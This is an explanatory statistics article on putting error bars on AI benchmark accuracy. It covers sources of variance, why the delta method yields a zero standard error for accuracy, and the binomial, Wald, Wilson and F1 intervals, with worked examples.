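# Error bars on accuracy: why the delta method fails on test-set scores, and what is used instead

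## What an accuracy score is meant to estimate, and what makes it vary

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Developers report it for both image classifiers and large language models, and readers use it to compare models. The score is somewhat uncertain because a test has a limited number of questions and many models do not answer the same question the same way twice. Evaluators express that uncertainty as an error bar, a range around the score. The delta method uses a derivative to calculate how uncertainty in a model's fitted parameters affects a result. It is a standard way to compute error bars for many other quantities, but it gives no usable error bar for accuracy. Several other methods do, but their error bars can differ by a factor of two or more on the same data, often because they estimate uncertainty in different quantities.

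Suppose a developer reports that a language model answered 164 of 200 test questions correctly, a score of 82%. Grading mistakes aside, that count is certain. An error bar makes sense only if the 82% is an estimate of something the developer did not observe. That could be the model's average score over many runs of the same test, its score on other questions of the same kind, or the score of another model trained in the same way. These quantities need error bars of different widths, and the right width for the first may be zero.

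### Three accuracies

An item is one test question or task, together with whatever a grader needs to mark an answer to it. The per-item score is the grade on one item, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, write W for an item, θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and h(W; θ) for the per-item score. The observed accuracy on m items is then a plain average:

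observed accuracy = (1/m) × [h(W₁; θ) + h(W₂; θ) + … + h(Wₘ; θ)]

In the example m is 200 and the sum in brackets is 164.

The item and the model's parameters completely determine an ordinary image classifier's score on that item. But a language model usually picks each word at random from a list of candidates with probabilities attached, so it may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each item i therefore has a probability pᵢ that a fresh answer from the model is correct. The model's score on that item in any one run is like a single toss of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ.

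Benchmark accuracy is the score the model would average on this fixed set of items over endless repeated runs, which is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)/m. Population accuracy is the score it would average over the whole population of items from which the test set was supposedly drawn. This is E[h(W; θ)], the expected score on an item W drawn at random from that population.

That population is sometimes concrete, such as all the emails a company will receive next month, but for most language-model tests it is imaginary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to suppose that a test's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets us use results on 200 particular questions to estimate the skill they were supposed to measure. It is also the weakest part of the argument, because test authors seldom draw questions at random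 from any population.

### What makes the score vary

Item noise is the variation in a score that comes from which items were chosen for the test. If some questions are harder for the model than others, a different set of 200 would have given a different score, even if the model always answers a given question the same way. Running the same test again doesn't reveal this variation, so an evaluator has to infer it from the spread of scores across items.

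Answer noise is the variation that arises when the same model gives different answers to the same item, and it can be observed directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, using three models. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words) at zero, the standard deviation between runs could exceed 1.5 points. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the subject, lists the sampling of words, hardware and the agent's environment among the causes of variation.

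Training variation arises because training on different data, or with a different random seed, produces a different model. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that adding or deleting a few training examples can change a classifier substantially, and that a neural network depends on its random initial weights. Once a developer has released a particular model, θ is fixed and training variation no longer matters to that model's users, though it still matters a great deal to anyone evaluating the training method.

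Dietterich also lists wrong labels in the test data as a source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge when a second language model does the grading. How much these choices matter depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. On a set of 141 safety items without a key, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. An evaluator can treat such choices as part of what is being tested, in which case they add nothing to the error bar, or can sample them too.

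Which sources of variation belong in the error bar depends on the question. Dietterich divided the field's statistical questions mainly by whether they concern one classifier or the algorithm that produces classifiers, and by whether the aim is to estimate an accuracy or to choose between two candidates. In one of his examples, a company sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. It ships one classifier and wants to know how accurate that classifier is. In another, a company sells an email program whose junk filter retrains itself on each user's mail. It ships an algorithm and needs to know how accurate the resulting filters will be on average. Dietterich assumed throughout that test examples are random draws from a population, so his scheme doesn't cover how a model does on one fixed, public set of items. Language-model benchmarks have made that question common, and it comes first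 in the table.

| Question | Item noise | Answer noise | Training variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this model do on these items? | No | Yes | No |
| How does this model do on the population of items? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How good are models from this training recipe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which of two models is better? | Yes, unless only these items matter; difficulty that both models share cancels out | Yes, from both models | Only if the question is about their recipes |

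### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would show if the evaluator repeated the sampling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A always gives the same answer to the same question, and it answers half of the questions in the population correctly. The number it gets right on a random test of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so the standard error of its accuracy is 5 percentage points. If A scores 50 and model B scores 52, B is not reliably the better model, even though both would give the same answers on a second run.

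For right-or-wrong scores, the usual estimate of the standard error, which Miller gives, is √(a(1 − a)/m), where a is the observed accuracy and m is the number of items. With 82% accuracy on 200 items, this is √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or about 2.7 points. Four times as many items would halve it.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives 76.7% to 87.3%.

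Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Suppose a model's population accuracy is exactly 80%, and a thousand evaluators each draw their own 200 items, run the model and compute a 95% interval. About 950 of the intervals should contain 80%. If only 880 do, the coverage is 88% and the method gives intervals that are too narrow. Statisticians find coverage by proof or simulation, because it can't be determined from a single interval. Actual coverage can be far from the stated level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual intervals have too little coverage on small benchmarks.

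Using data from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes on their answers, Messing found that the coverage of a simple 95% interval fell as the number of items grew. Extra items narrow the interval around the wrong value, because they don't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of judge and prompt.

### Why one interval cannot serve two targets

The same interval can have the right coverage for population accuracy and the wrong coverage for benchmark accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) start from this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3 in February 2026. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from population accuracy, which they call generalized accuracy and define as performance on all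 potential items similar to those in the benchmark. They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks.

NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares intervals for a selection of those models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The textbook interval, based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions. NIST also proposes mixed models, a form of regression, which narrow the interval for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

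The arithmetic behind this is short. In a single run, a right-or-wrong score that averages a has variance a(1 − a), and that variance splits exactly into two parts: the spread of the pᵢ across items, which is item noise, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is answer noise. Population accuracy needs both parts. Benchmark accuracy needs only answer noise. Here are three ways in which a model could have a benchmark accuracy of 82% on 200 items, on the assumption that the population has the same mix of items as the test:

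| The 200 items | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for population accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model always solves 164 and never solves 36 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| It always solves 140, never solves 12, and solves 48 half the time | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| It solves every item 82% of the time | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

In the top row, every further run would give 82% again. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses the same extreme, with half the problems always solved and half never, to show that an interval built for random draws of problems can have appreciable width around a target with no sampling noise. That interval covers the benchmark accuracy 100% of the time because it is wider than it needs to be. A single run with 164 correct answers is compatible with every row of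 the table, so an evaluator who wants the narrower interval has to run the model on each item at least twice.

Real benchmarks can be fairly close to the top row. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. They then tried treating a model's 495 attempts as 495 separate observations, which produced two errors that no single multiplier can correct. For the median model, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, because five attempts at one problem give much less information than one attempt at each of five problems. It was also about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set, because the analysis treated lasting differences in difficulty as chance variation.

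### Writing down the target and the population

The choice between the two targets is not a statistical one, and specialists differ on it. Wang holds that looking at answer noise alone is appropriate only when the specific questions are what matters, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public, or a famous open problem in mathematics. Ye would use the fixed target in more cases, including any comparison of two models on the same problems. But Ye also accepts that broad questions, such as whether a training method narrows what a model can reason about, usually concern a population. A leaderboard that reports only which model did better on its own items can leave out item noise. Most people who read a leaderboard, though, are more like a buyer who will put other questions to the model, and a buyer needs item noise included.

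The definition of the target must also specify what is being tested. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how dependably agent benchmarks rank their entries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same leaderboard can rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold very dependably but rank the underlying models poorly. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the pairs. For the models, with the scaffold treated as another source of noise, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097.

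Dietterich called identifying the sources of variation the first step in designing a statistical test. For an accuracy score, that means stating the target and the population before choosing a method. The population needs a more precise definition than "coding ability". Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent problems from the practice site LeetCode. They say the closest population they can define is the free, public problems that the site released in a window ending on 22 March 2026, and that even this is an idealisation because they took the latest problems rather than a random sample.

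The 82% score might be treated as an estimate of this model's accuracy, with this prompt and temperature, on chemistry questions that the same people would have written to the same instructions. Under this definition, the error bar has to include item noise and answer noise but can leave out training variation.

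## Why the delta method gives no usable error bar for accuracy

The delta method multiplies the uncertainty in a model's fitted parameters by the slope of the result with respect to those parameters. This works for predicted probabilities, average profits and rainfall forecasts. Accuracy on a fixed set of items almost always has a slope of zero, so the formula gives it a standard error of exactly zero.

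### From a slope to a standard error

Suppose a developer estimates a single parameter θ from data. The estimate θ̂ misses the true value θ₀ by a random amount. What the developer wants to know is some quantity q(θ) that depends on the parameter. If θ̂ is close to θ₀ and q is smooth, then q is nearly a straight line between the two, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the equation of that line:

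q(θ̂) ≈ q(θ₀) + q′(θ₀) × (θ̂ − θ₀)

Only θ̂ is random on the right-hand side. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant, so

Var[q(θ̂)] ≈ q′(θ₀)² × Var(θ̂)

The standard error of the result is therefore the standard error of the parameter times the absolute value of the slope at θ₀. Since nobody knows θ₀, the developer computes the slope at θ̂ instead.

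Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, illustrate this with survival rates. If a share θ of patients survives each year, then θ¹⁰ survives ten years. If the one-year rate is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01, the ten-year rate is 0.599 and the slope 10θ⁹ is 6.3, so the standard error of the ten-year rate is about 0.063. Computed directly, raising the one-year rate by 0.01 adds 0.066 to the ten-year rate, and lowering it by 0.01 subtracts 0.060. These changes differ slightly from 0.063 because θ¹⁰ is curved.

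With many parameters, the slope becomes a gradient g, which lists the slope of the result with respect to each parameter in turn. The variance of θ̂ becomes a matrix, which holds the variance of each parameter and the tendency of each pair to err together. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable) on n independent examples, the formula is

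V = (1/n) × gᵀ I⁻¹ g

where gᵀ is g written as a row and I is the Fisher information matrix. Fisher information measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around its peak. Kallus and McInerney explain why curvature matters: if the peak is sharp, a different sample of training data would move it only a little, and if the peak is flat, it could move a long way. Inverting the matrix turns sharpness into variance. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher information is 1/[p(1 − p)], so the variance of the estimated p after n tosses is p(1 − p)/n.

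The formula depends on these conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one population, and the fitted parameters are roughly normally distributed around their true values.
- Training has reached a stable optimum, and the Fisher information matrix has an inverse, which means that the likelihood is not flat in any direction.
- The result has a derivative at the true parameters, and the derivative is not zero.
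- The derivative changes little over the range where the estimate is likely to fall. Schmitt and colleagues require bounded second derivatives for this reason.

Large language models may not meet the second condition. Developers train them in stages with different objectives and often stop before the parameters converge. Kallus and McInerney warn that the method is unreliable if the parameters have not converged or the objective is changing. Even a model that met this condition would have difficulty meeting the third.

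### Accuracy is a step function

The margin on an item is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model gets the item right if the margin is positive. A small change in the parameters changes every margin slightly, but the observed accuracy stays the same unless a margin crosses zero. Each crossing changes the accuracy by 1/m, where m is the number of test items, so accuracy on 200 items can take only 201 values.

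Laber and Murphy (2012), in *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound*, treat two parameter settings as equivalent if both settings classify every item in a sample identically. This divides the parameter space into regions within which the error rate on the sample is constant. Their algorithm therefore searches a finite number of regions instead of infinitely many parameter settings.

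The delta method fails because accuracy is constant within each region of the parameter space, so its gradient g is zero there. The gradient doesn't exist on a border where the score jumps, but borders take up no volume, so a fitted model almost never lands exactly on one. Putting g = 0 into the formula gives V = 0 whatever the Fisher information is. For the model that answered 164 of 200 questions correctly, the result would be 82% ± 0.

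### A classifier with one threshold

A small example makes it possible to compare that zero with the actual uncertainty. Let each item have one feature X, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and let its correct label y be 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts 1 whenever x exceeds a threshold t. Items below the threshold get the prediction 0, which is right with probability 1 − x, and items above it get the prediction 1, which is right with probability x. Adding up both groups gives the population accuracy:

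A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − x) dx + ∫ₜ¹ x dx = (t − t²/2) + (1/2 − t²/2) = 1/2 + t − t²

This is a smooth curve with slope 1 − 2t. At t = 0.4 the accuracy is 0.74 and the slope is 0.2. If the developer estimated t from training data with a standard error of 0.05, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the population accuracy. This is a sensible estimate of how much the population accuracy would vary across different training sets.

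An evaluator with only 100 test items and no formula for A(t) has to work from the observed accuracy, which changes only when t passes the x of some item. Between items its slope is 0, so the delta method gives a standard error of 0. Yet moving t by 0.05 changes the prediction on about five of the 100 items, and each of them goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The score rises by one point if three improve and two get worse, and falls by five points if all five get worse. Even with t fixed, the score would vary from one set of 100 items to another, with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/100), or about 0.044.

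Comparing the scores at two nearby thresholds does not give a reliable estimate of the slope. At 0.40 and 0.45 the expected difference in accuracy is 0.75 points, which gives a slope of 0.15, not far from the true 0.2. But the difference depends on about five items, and its standard deviation across test sets is about 2.2 points. The estimated slope therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.45, three times its average. A wider gap would include more items but would measure the average slope over a longer stretch of the curve, and a much narrower one would usually contain no items and give zero again. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the same difficulty for another step-like score, whose flat regions differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so it is impossible to choose a suitable gap in advance.

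The smooth population curve has a trouble spot of its own. Its highest point is at t = 0.5, where accuracy is 0.75 and the slope is zero. The delta method's first-order term vanishes there even for someone who knows the curve exactly. What remains is the second-order term:

A(t̂) = 0.75 − (t̂ − 0.5)²

When the threshold has a standard error of 0.05, accuracy falls short of 0.75 by 0.0025 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0035. Accuracy cannot exceed 0.75, because a threshold that is too high lowers accuracy as much as one that is too low, so a symmetrical error bar would have the wrong shape.

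| | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Slope of population accuracy | 0.2 | 0 |
| Standard error from training, by the delta method on the population curve | 0.010 | 0 |
| Actual standard deviation from training | 0.011 | 0.0035 |
| Standard error by the delta method on 100 test items | 0 | 0 |
| Item noise on 100 test items | 0.044 | 0.043 |

Developers try to get close to the best threshold, so the right-hand column matters in practice. They seldom reach it exactly, because most training methods minimise something other than the error rate. Laber and Qian (2018) point out in *Generalization error for decision problems* that a linear classifier fitted by least squares may not be the one with the fewest errors.

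### What a correct slope would leave out

The delta method's error bar of zero on the test set reflects two separate faults. The first is the missing derivative, which the population curve would supply. The second is that the delta method, applied to a model's parameters, covers only variation from training, not variation from which items happened to be on the test. Using the population curve would therefore still give an error bar of only 0.01, less than a quarter of the 0.044 from item noise.

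Kallus and McInerney handle the two sources separately. They estimate the variance that comes from a finite evaluation set by the spread of the per-item scores,

(1/[m(m − 1)]) × Σ [h(Wⱼ; θ̂) − observed accuracy]²

and add it to the variance that comes from fitting the model. The sum is valid if the training and test data are independent. If they aren't, adding the two standard errors instead of the two variances gives an upper bound. In the threshold example the variances add up to 0.01² + 0.044², for a total standard error of 0.045, and item noise makes up about 95% of the total variance. The balance depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 items, item noise would fall to 0.0044 and training variation would be the larger part.

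A released model's threshold is fixed at 0.4, so the 0.01 drops out. Laber and Qian call inference for a fixed classifier "straightforward" because the observed error rate is an average of independent right-or-wrong grades and is therefore approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Laber and Murphy attribute this simplicity to the independent test set. The hard cases in their work are those where data are so scarce that the same examples must be used for both training and testing. An evaluator with a released model and a separate test set therefore doesn't need the delta method, and a repaired version would only give an error bar for a question about the training recipe.

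### When population accuracy has a slope

For that question, it matters when the population curve is smooth. Population accuracy is the probability that the margin on a random item is positive. A small change in a parameter can alter this probability only through items whose margins are close to zero, so the slope is

dA/dθ = (density of margins at zero) × (average rate at which the margins of those items change with θ)

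The density is the share of items per unit of margin very close to zero. If it exists and the margins change smoothly, accuracy has a derivative even though no single item's score does. In the threshold example, the margin is x − t for items labelled 1 and t − x for items labelled 0, and its density at zero is 1. Raising t increases the margin for a share 1 − t of the items at the boundary and reduces it for a share t, so the average rate is 1 − 2t, as before. At t = 0.4, raising t would move 60% of the items at the boundary from wrong to right and 40% from right to wrong.

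*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) relies on conditions of this kind. The data must have a smooth density, and the classifier's score must change as the input crosses the decision boundary, which makes the boundary a surface with no volume. The slope has a closed form in the special case where a linear classifier's scores are normally distributed within each class. The expected error is then a normal probability, and *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) derives its gradient from the class means and variances. Text questions are discrete, so a density of margins is an idealisation for them, but a reasonable one when the population of possible questions is huge.

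The delta method can be unreliable even when the derivative it needs exists. Laber and Qian simulated a classification problem in which one class forms a cluster around 0 and the other forms two clusters, around −2 and 2. A parameter δ controls how unequal the two outer clusters are. When they are equal (δ = 0), the best least-squares coefficients are exactly zero and every item lies on the boundary. For any δ above zero, the probability that an item lies exactly on the boundary is zero because the input is continuous, so the usual theory applies in the limit of large samples. But when δ is small, the coefficients are close to zero, and small changes in the training data can move the boundary a long way.

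A normal approximation can fail at any sample size a developer is likely to have. Laber and Qian drew training sets of 50 to 50,000 examples and compared the true error rate of the fitted classifier with a smooth stand-in for it. At δ = 0.25, the error rate needed about 5,000 examples to become as stable as the stand-in was at 500. At δ = 0.10, the error rate was still more variable at 50,000 examples than the stand-in was at 100. When they let δ shrink as 1/√n, the error rate never stabilized, however large the training set. Some of the stand-in's stability arises only because it gives almost every item a value near one half when the coefficients are close to zero, but that doesn't explain the instability of the error rate itself.

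A variant of the delta method differentiates with respect to the weight of each training example instead of the model's parameters, but it has the same problem. In a random forest, many decision trees vote on each item and the majority decides. *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022) notes that the resulting error rate is not necessarily a smooth function of the training data. As a workaround, the paper borrows the standard error already derived for regression, because with labels 0 and 1, a right-or-wrong error equals the squared difference between label and prediction. This equality motivates the formula but doesn't prove it is right, since the majority vote is still not smooth.

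### Greedy and sampled answers from a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and how it picks each token determines whether its accuracy has a slope. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. As the parameters change, the answer stays the same until two tokens tie for most probable at some step. Past the tie, the model writes a different token, and everything after it may differ too. Accuracy under greedy decoding is therefore a step function, like the accuracy of an image classifier. *Seq2Slate* (2018), a paper on ranking lists of search results, notes that when a model builds its output greedily, a small change in the scores can make the output jump, and the loss jumps with it.

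Sampling removes these jumps from the expected score. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a word with probability 0.45. Sampling produces that word 45% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time if it is the most probable. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which normally change smoothly with the parameters. The chance pᵢ of a correct answer to item i is the sum of the probabilities of all correct answers, so it also changes smoothly, as does benchmark accuracy, the average of the pᵢ.

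Developers already use this slope in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training raises the average reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as a nested average, first over problems and then over the model's sampled answers to each problem. This is population accuracy under another name. Its gradient follows from the policy gradient theorem, which *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) applies to the chance that a single sampled answer is correct:

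slope of pᵢ = average over sampled answers of [reward × slope of the answer's log-probability]

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so there is no need to differentiate the reward. In practice, a developer estimates the average from a limited number of sampled answers.

Sampling the answers makes the expected score smooth, but the evaluator never observes the expected score. A single run of the test gives only a count of right answers. If the evaluator fixes the random seed, that count is a step function of the model's token probabilities, because the same random numbers pick the same tokens until a change in the probabilities moves a boundary between tokens past one of those numbers.

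Temperature connects the two kinds of decoding. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, explains that a very low temperature makes the model almost always choose the top candidate, and a very high one makes all candidates almost equally likely. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the correct one leads by a margin of 0.2, the chance of a correct answer at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/T)).

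| Temperature | Chance of a correct answer | Slope at this margin | Slope if the two answers tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 12.5 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | None |

At a temperature of 0.02 the derivative exists everywhere, but it is close to zero for most margins and very large near a tie. A straight line fits such a curve only over a tiny range, so the delta method's fourth condition fails long before the temperature reaches zero. Many developers also remove the less probable candidates before sampling, which brings back some jumps because a candidate can drop off the list when its rank changes.

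Sampling at an ordinary temperature thus removes the first fault, the missing derivative, but not the second. The gradient of expected accuracy would show a developer how the score depends on training, but it would leave out both item noise and answer noise. In the example at temperature 1, the grade on that one question has a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.5, even with every parameter fixed.

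### The cost of the matrix

Even with a good gradient, the formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues, 2019) uses image classifiers with 93,322 and 122,570 parameters. The full matrix for the smaller one has 8.7 billion entries. For a language model with a billion parameters, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up about four million terabytes at four bytes per entry.

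The matrix also has to describe upward curvature in every direction, and Nilsen and colleagues report that the exact matrix of second derivatives seldom does after training. They corrected it and kept only the directions with the strongest curvature, which reduced the amount of computation to a multiple of the number of parameters. Their method produced useful rankings of images by uncertainty, but they applied it to the predicted class probabilities, which are smooth, and did not try to put an error bar on accuracy. Schmitt and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the matrix, so that computing the uncertainty takes little more work than computing one gradient. On quantities derived from the weather model GraphCast, such as the power output of a wind turbine, their results were about as good as those from an ensemble of models.

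For language models, most work on this matrix comes from research on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output depends on individual training examples and need the same kind of inverse. A common shortcut, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its block of the matrix with a product of two much smaller matrices. A corrected version, EK-FAC, also re-estimates the curvature along each direction. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares several shortcuts and describes K-FAC as the most faithful in theory and as requiring the most computation.

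Even with this shortcut, the matrix takes substantial storage and computation. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives the extra storage for EK-FAC as d² + p² + dp numbers for a layer with d inputs and p outputs. That is three times the number of weights in the layer if d and p are equal, and 5.25 times if one is four times the other. For Pythia-2.8B, a fairly small language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the stored result took up 41 GiB in the experiments of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). Collecting the statistics also requires a backward pass over the whole dataset, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). Outside evaluators usually don't have access to the training data or, for closed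 models, the parameters.

Better approximations will probably keep reducing the computing resources the delta method needs. They won't fix the error bar on observed accuracy, because a gradient of zero gives a variance of zero whatever matrix is used.

### Where the delta method does work

The delta method is useful in evaluation when the uncertain inputs are counts from the test rather than the model's parameters. Many scores are smooth functions of such counts. Different test items would have produced different counts, and the method estimates how much the score would vary as a result.

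The F1 score is the usual example. It applies to tasks where the model must find the items of some category, and it combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category) with recall (the share of items in the category that the model flagged). In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a model produces TP = 40, FP = 10, FN = 20 and TN = 30 on 100 items. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.667 and F1 is 80/110 = 0.727. Bowyer and colleagues derive the slope of F1 with respect to each of the four shares:

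| Outcome | Share of items | Slope of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | 0.40 | 0.496 |
| False positive | 0.10 | −0.661 |
| False negative | 0.20 | −0.661 |
| True negative | 0.30 | 0 |

The variance of F1 is 1/100 of the variance of these slopes across the items. The average slope is zero and the average squared slope is 0.2295, so the variance of F1 is 0.002295 and its standard error is about 0.048. A 95% interval for F1 runs from 0.63 to 0.82.

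Lam, Gopal and Jiang (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, get the same number with a single variable. They leave out the true negatives, which don't affect F1, and write F* for the share of true positives among the remaining items, here 40/70 = 0.571. F* is a proportion, so its standard error is √(0.571 × 0.429/70) = 0.059. F1 equals 2F*/(1 + F*), whose slope is 2/(1 + F*)² = 0.81. Multiplying the standard error by this slope gives 0.048 again.

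The same calculation applies to accuracy, which is the sum of the shares of true positives and true negatives, so the slopes are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Accuracy is 0.70 in this example, so their variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which gives the ordinary binomial standard error, √(0.21/100) = 0.046. The delta method therefore works for accuracy when the evaluator differentiates with respect to the counts, but it only reproduces a formula that was already available. It fails when the evaluator differentiates with respect to the model's parameters.

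The delta method is therefore useful for scores more complicated than a plain average. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, extended it to tasks with more than two categories. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, an evaluation of models that sort scientific papers for reviews, used their method for F1 and the bootstrap for every other measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied the delta method to accuracy corrected for an automated judge's mistakes. This corrected accuracy is a smooth ratio of three estimated proportions.

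These intervals still need a reasonably large test set. Bowyer and colleagues rate the delta method poor on small test sets, for both the coverage and the width of its intervals. With 9 true positives, 1 false positive and no false negatives, F1 is 0.947 and the 95% interval extends to 1.05, past the maximum of 1. With 10 true positives and no errors, F1 is 1 and the estimated variance is zero. Lam and colleagues call the first failure overshoot and the second degeneracy. The normal interval for plain accuracy has both problems.

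## Binomial and normal intervals for one model's score

When an evaluator tests a released model on a separate test set, only the choice of items and the model's sampled answers are random. Suppose the items are independent draws from a population. Before anyone knows which item will come up, the chance of a correct answer is the same for every draw, and that chance is the population accuracy, p. The number of correct answers k on m items then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

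P(k correct) = C(m, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the m items the model gets right.

### The standard error and the normal interval

A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance of a single score is p − p² = p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, which gives k a variance of mp(1 − p). Dividing k by m divides the variance by m², so the standard error of the observed accuracy a = k/m is

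√(p(1 − p)/m)

The evaluator doesn't know p and usually substitutes a. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent scores is approximately normal, and a normal quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The resulting interval is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/m)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

Many published error bars are only about half as long as a 95% interval. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI companies usually plot one standard error on each side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does.

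The Wald interval fails visibly on small tests. If a model gets 18 of 20 items right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20) = 0.067 and the interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03, although accuracy cannot exceed 1. If the model gets all 20 right, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

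They also give the condition for overshoot, a > m/(m + 1.96²). On any test of 14 or more items, the Wald interval therefore runs past 100% when the model makes one, two or three mistakes, but not when it makes more.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wald interval uses one standard error, calculated at the observed score, to judge every possible value of p. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed calculating it afresh for each candidate value. His interval contains every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

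|a − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/m), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[a + z²/(2m) ± z × √(a(1 − a)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

For a score of 18 correct out of 20, the interval runs from 0.699 to 0.972. If the model's population accuracy were 0.699, the standard error would be 0.103, and the observed 0.90 would be 1.96 standard errors higher. If it were 0.972, the standard error would be only 0.037, and 0.90 would be 1.96 standard errors lower. The interval extends further below 0.90 than above it because the standard error is larger for accuracies closer to one half.

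The midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed accuracy and one half, as if the evaluator had added about four imaginary items and the model had got two of them right. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned this into a shortcut that adds two right answers and two wrong ones, then calculates the Wald interval. The shortcut works well in most cases, but the interval can still extend above 1. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives 0.81 to 1.03.

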